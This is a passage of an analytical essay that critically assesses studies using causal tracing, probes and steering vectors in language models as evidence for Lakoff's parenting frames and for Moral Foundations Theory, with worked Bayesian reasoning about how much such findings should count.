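| Llama-3-8B | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The largest model did well, but the oldest, Llama-2-7B, did badly. It also detected a nurturant parent in 74 of the 120 texts about other things.

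The middle row matters most because Llama-3-8B is the model whose internal representations the researchers later examined. It recognised most of the strict-father texts, but it also rated 13 of the 16 as strongly nurturant. Some overlap is reasonable, since a father who checks his child's homework fits both frames, and the father in the proverb disciplines his son out of love. But the model rarely rated the nurturant-parent texts as strict. Perhaps it treats any parent who takes an interest in a child as nurturing. Its answers don't separate the two ideals nearly as cleanly as Lakoff does.

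### Causal tracing

The third experiment used causal tracing, a method for finding which internal representations matter to a particular answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it to study how models recall simple facts. It requires running the model on the same sentence many times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its internal representation at every token and layer.
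2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representations of the words "Space Needle" before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored runs, they keep the noise but put back one recorded representation, at a single token and layer, and see how far the probability recovers.

The effect of a representation is the probability of "Seattle" in the run where it is restored minus the probability in the corrupted run. Suppose the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the researchers restore one representation. The effect is then 0.4, half of what the noise removed. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where the relevant information is.

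Meng and colleagues averaged the maps for 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL and found two sites with large effects. The early site is at the last token of the subject (roughly, "Needle"), in the middle layers. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers. They call the late site "unsurprising" because the model computes its prediction from the representation there.

Asghari and Nenno had Llama-3-8B-Instruct complete the sentence 'In the "strict father" frame, misbehavior is met with' and a matching sentence for the nurturant parent. Following Lakoff, they counted "punishment and discipline" as the correct ending for the first and "empathy and understanding" for the second. They then added noise to the frame's name and restored the model's representations one at a time. The correct ending came back when they restored the representation of either the name's last token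 in the early layers or the prompt's last token in the later layers.

These are essentially the sites where the same model handles ordinary facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Llama-3-8B-Instruct on facts such as "Lionel Messi plays for FC Barcelona" and found an early site at the end of the subject's name and a late site where the model gives its answer. So the trace shows that the model processes the name of a frame much as it processes the name of a footballer. This is also unsurprising, because the name alone indicates which frame the sentence is about, so removing it must spoil the answer and restoring it must help. A sentence about what burning candles give off according to phlogiston theory would presumably produce a similar map.

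The trace is even less informative about the theory because of how the correct endings were chosen. Asghari and Nenno asked language models to describe the frames and used the descriptions to help choose the sentences. A model that completes such a sentence correctly has learned either what Lakoff wrote or just that strict people punish misbehaviour.

### A probe tested on about 16 texts

For the last experiment, the researchers trained probes at layer 17, one of the first layers in the late site, using the representation of each text's last token. That representation consists of 4,096 numbers, or dimensions. A probe with so many dimensions can memorise a small set of texts, so the researchers repeatedly discarded the least useful ones until five were left, and then one.

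They trained one probe to tell strict-father texts from control texts, which evoked neither parenting frame, and another to do the same for nurturant-parent texts. Each group had about 39 texts, and they held out a fifth of them for testing. With five dimensions, the held-out scores were 0.94 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturant parent. With one dimension, they were 0.81 and 0.88. Asghari and Nenno find it fascinating that one dimension out of 4,096 can separate the texts so well.

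The scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the texts labelled "strict father" that really are strict-father texts. Recall is the share of the real strict-father texts that the probe finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is 1 when the probe makes no mistakes, and it is low if either precision or recall is low.

Two groups of 39 make 78 texts, and a fifth of 78 is about 16, or 8 from each group. If a probe labels 9 of these 16 texts "strict father" and is right about 7, its precision is 7/9, its recall is 7/8, and its F1 score is 0.82. If it also labels 6 of the 8 control texts correctly, its F1 score for that group is 0.80. The average is 0.81, the published score for the strict father with one dimension, so that score corresponds to 13 correct answers out of 16. On the same assumptions, the other three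 scores correspond to 15, 14 and 14 correct answers.

A score of 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 54% to 96%. Random guessing would score that high only about 1% of the time, so the probe probably detected a real difference between the groups. The roughly 62 training texts add little evidence, because the best of 4,096 dimensions would probably sort about 45 of them correctly by luck.

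The probe may have picked up a very simple difference. Every strict-father text contained the word "father", while the control texts were about things like nature, viruses and Plato's cave. A program that searched for the word "father" would find all 8 held-out strict-father texts. It would match the five-dimension probe if one of the 8 control texts also mentioned a father, and the one-dimension probe if three did. Asghari and Nenno removed "strict" and "nurturing" from texts that revealed the answer, but they left in the word "father". Their strict-father probe therefore has the same weakness as a concept vector built from texts about stern fathers and weather reports.

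Asghari and Nenno don't report a probe trained to tell strict-father texts from nurturant-parent texts. That would have been more informative, because both groups of texts are full of parents and children. The two probes they do report used different dimensions, 133 for the strict father and 529 for the nurturant parent, which is slight evidence that they weren't both just detecting families. But when many dimensions carry overlapping information, probes trained on two small samples can easily end up using different ones.

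The texts also differed in who wrote them. To bring the parenting groups up to 39 texts each, the researchers had GPT-4 write about 20 more stories for each group, so more than half of the strict-father texts came from GPT-4. The control texts seem to have come from the earlier collection, and GPT-4 can't have written more than about a fifth of that. The probes may partly detect GPT-4's style, or the difference between a newly written story and a Bible passage.

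The selection of texts also made the task easier by removing borderline cases. The researchers kept a strict-father text only if both the human graders and a Llama model classified it as evoking the frame, and a control text only if it evoked neither parenting frame. The labels therefore came partly from the model's own answers. If a model's answers distinguish two kinds of text, its internal representations must differ between them somewhere, so a successful probe adds little.

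Asghari and Nenno concede much of this. They write that the probe "may well be using shortcuts", such as detecting "authority" or "punishment" in one group and "care" in the other, and they list the most common words so that readers can judge. They still take the single distinctive dimension as a sign that the elements of each frame reinforce one another. That doesn't follow, because a dimension that tracked only fathers, or only punishment, could have performed equally well. They suggest strengthening or weakening frames as future work, but they didn't steer the model along either dimension, so there is no evidence yet that it uses these dimensions when it writes about parents or politics.

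### From the family to the nation

Even a flawless version of this probe would not test the link from family to politics that makes Lakoff's theory distinctive. To look for that link in a model, a researcher would need political texts, such as a speech against welfare that never mentions parents, but the texts in this study were mostly about families. The most common words in the strict-father group were "father", "discipline", "children", "figure" and "son", and in the nurturant-parent group they were "children", "parent", "child", "love" and "care".

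Mistral's invented Banks plot was an exception, since its strict father sets out to impose moral order on a whole society. But the grading may have removed other texts like it. The graders decided that a dictator resembles a strict father without being one, and Asghari and Nenno give this as an example of why texts failed. The decision is sensible as a reading of ordinary English, but the likeness between rulers and parents is central to Lakoff's theory.

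Stories about families are a poor substitute for political texts, because people on both sides write about children in much the same way. In *How Polarized are Online Conversations about Childhood?*, Green and Hobbs (2024) studied 375,000 tweets mentioning children or kids, using an existing dataset that links Twitter accounts to American voter records. Democrats' and Republicans' tweets usually differed no more than women's and men's. So a model could represent family life in great detail and learn little about politics from it. This doesn't refute Lakoff, and Green and Hobbs distinguish talking about children from thinking of the nation as a family.

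Researchers could test the link in models. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, instructed 12 models to endorse or reject various moral values and then gave them the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10. Models scored on average 6.8 points more authoritarian on the social scale when instructed to endorse respect for authority than when instructed to reject it. The experiment would need few changes to test ideals of parenting.

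A positive result would still need careful interpretation. The gap in Yuan and colleagues' experiment grew to 9.3 points when the models had to pick the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with those values. The models evidently associate certain values with certain politics, and they could have learned those associations from political speech or books about political psychology.

Two other papers from 2026 come closer to the metaphor itself. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked inside seven models for a difference between literal and metaphorical language, using short sentences such as "The welcome is warm". They found directions that separate the two, and steering along them changed how the models read a sentence. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B explained "icy", said of a pavement, as extremely cold and slippery before steering, and as extremely cold and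 unfriendly with the metaphorical direction added. Steering turned this model's literal explanations into metaphorical ones in 44% of cases, but metaphorical ones into literal ones in only 3%.

This shows that models distinguish metaphorical from literal language, which they would have to do if they used the metaphor of the nation as a family. But the direction Li and colleagues found is general and contains nothing specific about families or nations. It was trained on eight kinds of adjective together, from temperature to taste, and in Llama-3.1-8B it worked better than directions trained on each kind separately. None of the sentences were political.

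Leto, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, searched political text instead. They had a language model pick out metaphors in tweets about immigration, news articles about abortion and gun control, and 94 episodes of popular American political podcasts. A second procedure sorted the metaphors into groups without using a list of expected metaphors. The groups included some familiar metaphors, such as immigration as a flood or an invasion, and some less familiar ones, such as background checks for gun buyers as the defences of a building. The nation as a family isn't among the groups they report.

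That absence counts somewhat against Lakoff. Leto and colleagues concentrated on the groups that best distinguished left from right, and the family metaphor should have ranked high if it divides conservatives from liberals as deeply as he believes. But they counted only metaphorical verbs, so they would have caught "coddling criminals" and missed "the nanny state." The groups also predicted political side poorly, with F1 scores of only 0.53 to 0.55. And the method assumes Lakoff's more general theory that metaphors structure thought, so it could not have provided fully independent support even if the family metaphor had appeared.

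An older study supports the same conclusion. Cienki (2005), in *Metaphor in the "Strict Father" and "Nurturant Parent" cognitive models*, examined televised debates between two presidential candidates and found few expressions that directly reflected the metaphors Lakoff had proposed. Wehling cites hundreds of strict-father and nurturant-parent expressions from the 2000 debates, but by a looser standard, since they only had to fit one of the ideals. Lakoff could answer that a metaphor can guide people's reasoning without appearing in their words. But a language model learns from the words, so the less often the metaphor appears in political speech, the more a model's knowledge of it must come from other text, including what Lakoff's readers have written.

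Finding the metaphor in a model would not be enough to support Lakoff's account, because people on opposite sides can share a metaphor. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026) reports that both liberals and conservatives use animal metaphors in tweets about immigration. Conservatives tend to use more colourful and more negative ones, while liberals write that families shouldn't be treated like animals, or call immigration agents predators and immigrants their prey. A model could learn to connect immigrants with animals without learning which party says what. Likewise, a connection between nation and family would support Lakoff's account only if the strict father led to conservative positions and the nurturant parent to liberal ones, and Asghari and Nenno's experiments didn't measure political positions.

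## How much should such a finding raise confidence in the theory?

Suppose a new team repeats Asghari and Nenno's search with thousands of texts and proper controls, and this time the strict-father probe works perfectly. How much more confident should the team become that Lakoff is right? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, reduces the question to one multiplication:

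odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The odds of a theory are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who gives the theory a probability of 0.30 starts with odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two possibilities predict the finding:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | theory true) / P(finding | theory false)

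Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

Finding a theory's concept in a language model supports the theory only to the extent that the concept would probably have been missing if the theory were false. This is easy to forget when the theory predicts the finding. For example, if conservatives think of the nation as a strict father's family, a model trained on their writing should contain a strict-father concept.

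Two cases show how much this matters, though their numbers are invented and only illustrate the calculation. In the first, the training text contains a lot of writing about the theory, so the team would find the concept with probability 0.98 if the theory is true and 0.95 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which raises the odds of the theory being true from 0.43 to 0.44 and the probability from 0.30 to 0.31.

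In the second case, the training text contains none of the theory's discourse, so the concept is harder to find even if the theory is true. The probability of finding it is 0.60 if the theory is true and 0.10 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises the odds to 2.57 and the theory's probability to 0.72. The finding supports the theory far more strongly than in the first case.

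The 0.10 in the second case may be too low for the strict father, since a model could get that concept from the ordinary meanings of the two words. If the figure is 0.55 instead, the probability rises only to 0.32. Removing the theory's discourse therefore helps only when word meanings alone would not produce the finding.

### Two routes into the model

The ratio is close to 1 in the first case because the model could learn the concept from two sources. It could learn it from conservatives' ordinary speech and writing, if these reflect such thinking, or from Lakoff's books and their retellings, even if conservatives don't think in terms of a strict father at all. If the books and retellings are enough by themselves, the model will have the concept whether or not conservatives think this way, so finding it is almost no evidence about them.

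Philosophers call this relation screening off. One fact screens off a second from a third if, once the first is known, the second makes no difference to the probability of the third. *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs during 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% probability to the pavement being slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is night should not change this, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the same way, when a theory has been discussed enough:

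P(concept in model | much discourse, theory true) ≈ P(concept in model | much discourse, theory false)

The parallel is imperfect because conservative thought can reach a model through text other than Lakoff's books. Writing about a theory explains away the finding only to the extent that this writing alone would have produced the concept in the model. If a theory is known only from three obscure articles, they might explain away almost none of the finding.

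Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out a similar problem about human opinion. A guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. If the guru accepts a claim, does the agreement of his followers make it more credible? Write H for the claim, X for the guru's accepting it and Y for a follower's accepting it. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

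The first fraction is the evidence from the guru. The second is what the follower adds, and it equals 1, meaning the follower adds nothing, if the follower is as likely to agree with the guru when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. This holds even if the follower copies the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

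A model that learned "strict father" from Lakoff's readers is a reflector of this kind, and a dozen models that learned from much the same text are like a dozen followers of one guru. The models provide weaker evidence than the followers do, because a follower at least believes the claim, while a model can have the concept without accepting the claim.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can count. The second person may have reached it independently, like another eyewitness, or may have heard the first person's reasons and tested them. A model that learned the concept from conservative speeches would resemble the other eyewitness. Models also learn from Lakoff's critics, but that doesn't make them resemble the person who tested the reasons. A critic who refutes the theory has to write "strict father" about as often as an admirer does, so criticism also helps to put the concept into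 the model.

### Popular because it fits?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A blind follower might provide some evidence, because he may have chosen his guru well. Likewise, Lakoff may have many readers because they recognised their relatives and politicians in his descriptions. The second route into the model would then depend partly on the truth of the theory, and the amount written about the theory would itself be evidence for it.

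This is the best reply to the screening-off argument, but it relies on the theory's popularity as evidence, and people knew about that before anyone looked inside a model. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that 3% of true theories and 2% of false ones become as popular as Lakoff's. Learning that the theory is popular should then raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.39. Finding the concept in a model afterwards raises it only to 0.40. Treating the model finding as a second large piece of support counts the popularity twice.

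Popularity also seems to be a poor guide to truth, at least in the sciences that study people. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) compared how often articles in the behavioural and brain sciences were cited with several signs of quality. They checked the accuracy and strength of the statistics in 45,144 articles, and whether results held up in 190 replication attempts. Citations predicted quality weakly and inconsistently, and sometimes the relationship was negative. Earlier research that they review had linked citations to features unrelated to quality, such as the length of an article's title and whether the title contained a colon.

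Researchers cite a finding less after it fails to replicate, but only slightly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers whose results had failed to replicate and estimated that publishing the failure reduced citations by an average of 14% over 14 years. A language model's training text is corrected even less, because a drop in new citations doesn't delete the old text.

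Journals may not filter out most false claims before they become popular. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large study from 2026, tested claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, many of them well known. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, and a broad theory can survive the failure of one experiment. Still, these results make it hard to believe that true theories are many times more likely than false ones to become famous.

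### Evidence about minds or about writing?

A language model learns about conservatives only from text, so even a finding with a high likelihood ratio might support a claim about how people write without showing how they think. Philosophers of science disagree about how far the inference can go.

The most cautious position is that language models describe only their training text. Veres, whose view Ladyman and Nefdt discuss in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, would rename them "corpus models", after the corpus, or collection of texts, they are trained on. Ladyman and Nefdt agree that they are good models of their corpora but think they can be more. The training text is a sample of everything people write, and if a model also predicts text from outside the sample, it has captured some of the structure of language. Ladyman and Nefdt are less confident that such a model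 reveals how human minds produce language, because a scientific model can predict well while getting the causes wrong. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures.

That example shows why it is hard to confirm Lakoff's theory with a language model, since the theory's central claim is about causes. A model could predict every conservative speech on welfare and still misrepresent what causes them, as Earth-centred astronomy did with the motions of the planets. Politicians also choose words to win votes, so their speeches are themselves an imperfect guide to their thoughts.

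Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find that researchers often assume a model does what humans do if its behaviour matches human data, and then conclude from a match that it does. They argue that nobody really believes this assumption, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) recounts their example of two clocks that look identical from outside, though one is digital and the other analogue. If a model works as humans do, it should behave as humans do, but arguing backwards from the behaviour to the mechanism is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

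Guest and Martin's objection is right as a point about proof. But scientists often argue from successful predictions back to theories, and Bayes' rule explains when they may. A correct prediction supports a theory if it would have been unlikely were the theory false. Guest and Martin don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems either, so their objection leads back to the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the theory is false. Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the objection, because opening the digital clock doesn't show how the analogue one works.

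Other researchers see a larger role for models, provided that the training text is controlled. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe models that were trained only on sentences in which the subject stands next to the verb, but still made the two agree when many words separated them. Such experiments show what a learner can pick up from a given kind of text, and they count against the claim that grammar can't be learned from data even in principle. Millière and Buckner add that the experiments don't show how children learn grammar, because ordinary models learn from vastly more words than any child hears.

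A similar experiment could show whether ordinary political writing is enough to teach a model to associate strict fathers with conservatism. The result would be direct evidence about the writing. Conclusions about the writers' minds would still need evidence from people, such as the surveys and experiments on Lakoff's theory.

### Misses and surprises

Taken literally, the numbers in the first case imply that a failed search would lower the theory's probability from 0.30 to 0.15. The probability of a failed search is 0.02 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false.

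A miss would cast more doubt on the search method than on the theory. If a probe failed to find phlogiston in a model that could explain phlogiston well, nobody would conclude anything about chemistry. Suppose 4% of such searches are faulty, and a faulty search misses the concept half the time whether or not the theory is true. Faulty searches would then account for every miss expected if the theory were true, and a miss would raise the probability that the search was faulty from 4% to about 49%. The effect of a miss on the theory also depends on very small, invented probabilities. Changing the probability of finding the concept if the theory is false from 0.95 to 0.97 would barely change how much a success supports the theory, but after a miss the theory would have a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.15.

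Guest and Martin complain that researchers often accept a network's successes as evidence that it works like a human brain and treat its failures as reasons to adjust the network. When a search fails to find a much-discussed concept in a language model, researchers have a good excuse to blame the search method. But if they would use that excuse, a failed search would hardly count against the theory, so a successful one can't support it much.

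A finding is more useful when writing about the theory would not have led anyone to expect it. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) recommend testing models on the specific contrasts where rival theories disagree, since a model can match people well on average and still fail on those contrasts. A finding can be valuable without being very probable. For example, a finding with a probability of 0.30 if the theory is true and 0.10 if it is false would raise confidence in the theory from 0.30 to 0.56.

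*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) applies such a design to Beck's cognitive model, a psychological theory in which beliefs about oneself lie behind everyday automatic thoughts. The researchers trained six versions of one language model, each on automatic thoughts that expressed a different belief. Three accounts of what this training does make different predictions. If the model learns only loose associations, its other answers should change in no particular direction. If it learns a gloomy or cheerful tone, all the negative beliefs or all the positive ones should shift together. If it acquires the belief itself, its answers should change in the area that belief concerns (worth, connection or competence).

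This can distinguish a belief from a tone of voice, but it doesn't show whether the finding supports Beck's theory or only reflects writing about it, because a model may have learned from therapy manuals which thoughts go with which beliefs. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises the same concern about psychological questionnaires. A model that answers an established questionnaire coherently may be retrieving similar examples from its training text.

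A better test of Lakoff's theory would use a point on which the discourse differs from people's own answers. Lakoff calls the two family ideals opposites, but the surveys found no opposition between them. If a model asked to predict individual people's answers also showed no opposition, the result would be hard to attribute to Lakoff's books, so it would be evidence that the model had learned about people from other text. It would also be evidence against Lakoff's claim that the ideals are opposites.

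## Do moral foundations found in models support the theory that names them?

Unlike Asghari and Nenno, Yu and colleagues draw a conclusion about people from what they found inside language models. They conclude that human morality has several distinct parts and isn't all about harm. They tested 14 models with over a thousand vignettes, and they steered the models as well as examining their internals, so this kind of inference has a much better chance of succeeding here than it did in the search for the strict father.

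### Several foundations or one

Moral Foundations Theory holds that evolution prepared human minds to respond to five problems our ancestors faced, each with its own quick moral intuition: protecting children, cooperating with partners, holding coalitions together, living in hierarchies and avoiding disease. The corresponding foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Upbringing and culture determine how much weight a person gives to each. Care and fairness are called "individualising" because they protect individuals, and the other three are called "binding" because they hold groups together. The theory's best-known political claim is that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five foundations.

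The rival theory Yu and colleagues have in mind is the theory of dyadic morality, by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. The dyad is a pair, someone who does harm and someone who suffers it. On this theory, people judge an act wrong because they perceive harm in it, and moral concerns seem varied because people perceive different things as harmful. Someone who condemns flag burning might see it as hurting veterans or the country. A moral foundations theorist would say the same person is reacting to disloyalty, whether or not they see a victim.

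So the theories differ on what makes an act seem wrong, but under all of them, burning a flag is a different sort of act from punching a stranger, and people can tell the two apart.

### From vignettes to vectors

Yu and colleagues began with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, about 130 one-sentence scenarios that psychologists wrote to illustrate breaches of particular foundations. In one breach of care, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. The set also includes breaches of social norms, which are odd or rude but not immoral. The researchers had GPT-5-mini write more scenarios of each type, for a total of 1,325, a little over 200 per category.

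The theory's categories enter the study here. The instructions for new scenarios about emotional harm, for example, ruled out physical harm, threats, authority roles and conflicts between groups. These exclusions make sense for getting clean examples, but they also build some of the separation between foundations into the texts. They leave out mixed cases that occur in real life, such as a boss humiliating an employee for being disloyal.

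Experts reviewed the new scenarios, and 39 people, mainly doctoral students, rated how wrong the acts were. The new scenarios averaged 3.31 out of 5 and the originals 3.45, so the new acts seem about as wrong as the old ones. But these ratings can't show whether people who had never heard of the theory would sort the acts into the same five groups.

The researchers used these scenarios to build a concept vector for each foundation at every layer, with the social-norm scenarios as the comparison texts. They also built vectors that contrast one foundation with another.

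To check whether the vectors worked on ordinary writing, the researchers used posts from a collection of 61,200 Reddit posts that people had labelled with the theory's categories. They kept only posts with a single, confident label, which again removed the mixed cases. They gave the model each post without its label and measured how far the post's representation extended along the vector. If the care vector captures care, posts labelled "care" should score higher than posts with no moral content.

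### How far apart are the posts?

The researchers measured the difference with a standardised Wasserstein distance. When two groups are the same size, one can calculate it by sorting the scores in each group, matching lowest with lowest and so on up to the highest, and averaging the gaps. Dividing by the spread within the groups makes the result comparable between models:

standardised distance = average gap between matched scores / standard deviation within groups

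Suppose three care posts score 3, 5 and 7 on the care vector, and three non-moral posts score 2, 4 and 6. The group means differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each group is 2, so the distance between the groups is 0.5 standard deviations.

A second measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), is the probability that a randomly chosen care post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post. In the example, the care post scores higher in 6 of the 9 possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.67. Chance would produce an AUC of 0.50, and an AUC of 1 means every care post scores higher than every non-moral one.

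Seven of the 14 models were base models, which had gone through only the first stage of training. In all seven, the posts for each of the five foundations scored higher than the non-moral posts. Across these 35 pairs of model and foundation, the distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 and every AUC was above 0.55.

These differences are consistent but mostly small. Loyalty had the weakest results, with a median distance of 0.24 and a median AUC of 0.56, so a loyalty post typically outscored a non-moral post only 56% of the time. If the scores in both groups formed bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by about 90% at a distance of 0.24 and by about 72% at 0.71, the largest distance.

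The distances also come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than non-moral ones in a third of the layers on average. Picking the best layer is common practice and a reasonable way to find where a model represents something, but it makes 35 successes out of 35 less surprising.

### Separable from what?

All 35 results come from comparing moral posts with non-moral ones. The harm-based theory predicts the same results, which seriously weakens the argument against it.

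A model with just one moral direction, which measures perceived harm, could produce the same 35 successes. If Schein and Gray are right, the scenarios for all five foundations involve perceived harm, and those about social norms mostly don't. Subtracting the social-norm average would then give five vectors that all point roughly along the harm direction, and each would separate its own foundation's posts from non-moral posts.

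Comparisons between foundations, which Yu and colleagues report in an appendix, are more relevant. Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, but loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable in all 14, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care. The models thus seem to distinguish about three kinds of moral content: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority.

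That is still more than one kind, but it isn't the structure that Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) describes. The authors say these comparisons are not "a direct test of MFT" as an account of human moral thinking. They attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance.

This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion. If training can push two foundations together in a model without this being evidence about people, the same could be true when it keeps two foundations apart, so results that fit the theory need as much caution as results that don't.

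In a smaller study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six foundations (the usual five plus liberty) on three models from the research institute Ai2. Each probe had to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. In the main model, OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on very few test sentences.

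Reblitz-Richardson then measured the cosine between the directions the probes had learned, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.26 between foundations, compared with 0.013 between six unrelated concepts, such as tense and grammaticality. So the moral directions are distinct, but they share a component that the unrelated concepts lack. A pluralist can cite the differences as support, and a harm theorist can cite the shared component. Reblitz-Richardson adds that this component might not be specifically moral, since moral sentences also tend to be emotional.

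The six directions filled as many dimensions as they could, but six random directions would have done the same, because a space of 2,048 dimensions has so much room. Their separation is therefore not strong evidence that the foundations are irreducible.

Reblitz-Richardson also had an algorithm group the moral sentences by their internal representations in a larger model, without supplying the foundations' names. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the groups' agreement with the foundations never exceeded 0.032. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since such algorithms group texts by whatever differs most between them, which could be style or subject matter. Still, the algorithm barely recovered foundations that were easy to find when the researcher supplied them.

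The theory's division into individualising and binding foundations didn't appear either. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the theory's split had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by coincidence. Even so, it never ranked higher than fourth at any layer of the main model.

### Kinds of harm

Even if all five foundations were perfectly separable in a language model, this would not refute the harm-based theory. A model can surely distinguish texts about burns from texts about drowning, though both are harms. If betrayal, disobedience and degradation are also ways of harming someone, a model that predicts text well should still represent them differently, because people describe them in different words and they have different consequences.

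Yu and colleagues' work with sparse autoencoders suggests that the foundations can be divided further in the models, although they call them "irreducible" dimensions. The features closest to each foundation's vector were more specific than the foundation itself. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, some care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. If being separable made a category basic, physical suffering and emotional distress would each need their own foundation.

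The theory also shaped how the researchers interpreted these features. They gave GPT-5.1 passages that activated a feature, along with definitions of the five foundations, and asked it to choose one foundation or none. It chose care for a feature that responded to graphic descriptions of atrocities, which is hard to dispute. But it chose authority for a feature that responded to mentions of assistants, including an assistant professor, and fairness for one that responded to the strength of evidence in studies. Human experts checked the labels and corrected about 8% of cases, but left these unchanged. GPT-5.1 couldn't classify the passages by who was harmed and how, so the labelling couldn't have favoured the harm-based theory.

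Deciding between the theories requires knowing why people condemn an act. It would count against the harm-based theory if people kept condemning an act after they were convinced that it hurts nobody, and against Moral Foundations Theory if their condemnation rose and fell with the harm they perceived. The distance between two groups of Reddit posts doesn't bear on this. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that it is unclear how the structures they found relate to dyadic morality.

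### Steering the answers

Yu and colleagues next steered the models along each foundation's vector, at several strengths in both directions, while they answered the MFQ-2, a recent version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The score for each item was the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, a model that gave a 20% probability to answer 3 and an 80% probability to answer 4 would score 3.8.

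In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the vector. Performance on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the researchers checked, so steering left those models' general knowledge largely intact. These results are good evidence that the vectors influence answers about morality.

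But the result of 68 out of 70 is probably less remarkable than it looks. The researchers tried every layer and, among those where the response was nearly linear, kept the one with the steepest rise. A small push to a model's internal representation often produces a roughly proportional response, whatever the direction of the push, and a random push is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it. With dozens of layers to choose from, many random vectors might pass the test at one of them. Running the same search with random vectors would show how many.

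They also scored each vector only on its matching foundation. A vector that increased a model's emphasis on morality in general would raise the care score when labelled "care" and the loyalty score when labelled "loyalty", so it would pass all five tests.

The scenarios, the labels on the Reddit posts and the questionnaire all come from the theory. Morteza Dehghani, one of the authors, also helped develop the questionnaire and the Reddit collection. Researchers have good reason to use instruments they know well, but these instruments share a set of definitions, so agreement between them is weak evidence for the theory. It shows that models apply the definitions consistently across scenarios, posts and questionnaire items. A model could do the same with a false theory if the theory's categories were clear enough to learn.

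### The best evidence for the authors

Three of the results are harder to dismiss. First, the directions already exist in base models, so companies didn't create them by training assistants to sound ethical. Reblitz-Richardson found that they also form early, within the first 5,000 of the 36,000 training steps tracked in one model. But base models learn from the web, which contains plenty of writing about moral foundations as well as ordinary moral argument, so the directions could come from either.

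The comparison with social norms is also well chosen. It comes from a different research tradition, which distinguishes moral rules from conventions, and makes it unlikely that the vectors only detect strange behavior. The researchers also checked the emotional tone of the scenarios. Loyalty scenarios were more positive on average than social norm scenarios, and authority scenarios were more negative, so a simple good-or-bad direction is unlikely to explain all five vectors. The vectors also worked on Reddit posts, most of which were written by people who weren't discussing moral psychology, so the models must have learned something about everyday moral language.

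The third result is that steering changed models' answers to questionnaires from outside the theory. The researchers built a vector that runs from authority towards care and applied it while models answered 21 questions based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Psychologists have found that people who emphasise the binding foundations tend to value tradition and conformity and to be conservative. Steering towards care should therefore raise two of Schwartz's values, universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the model describe itself as more liberal. The researchers chose the layer using the moral foundations questionnaire, so they didn't tune the vector to Schwartz's questions.

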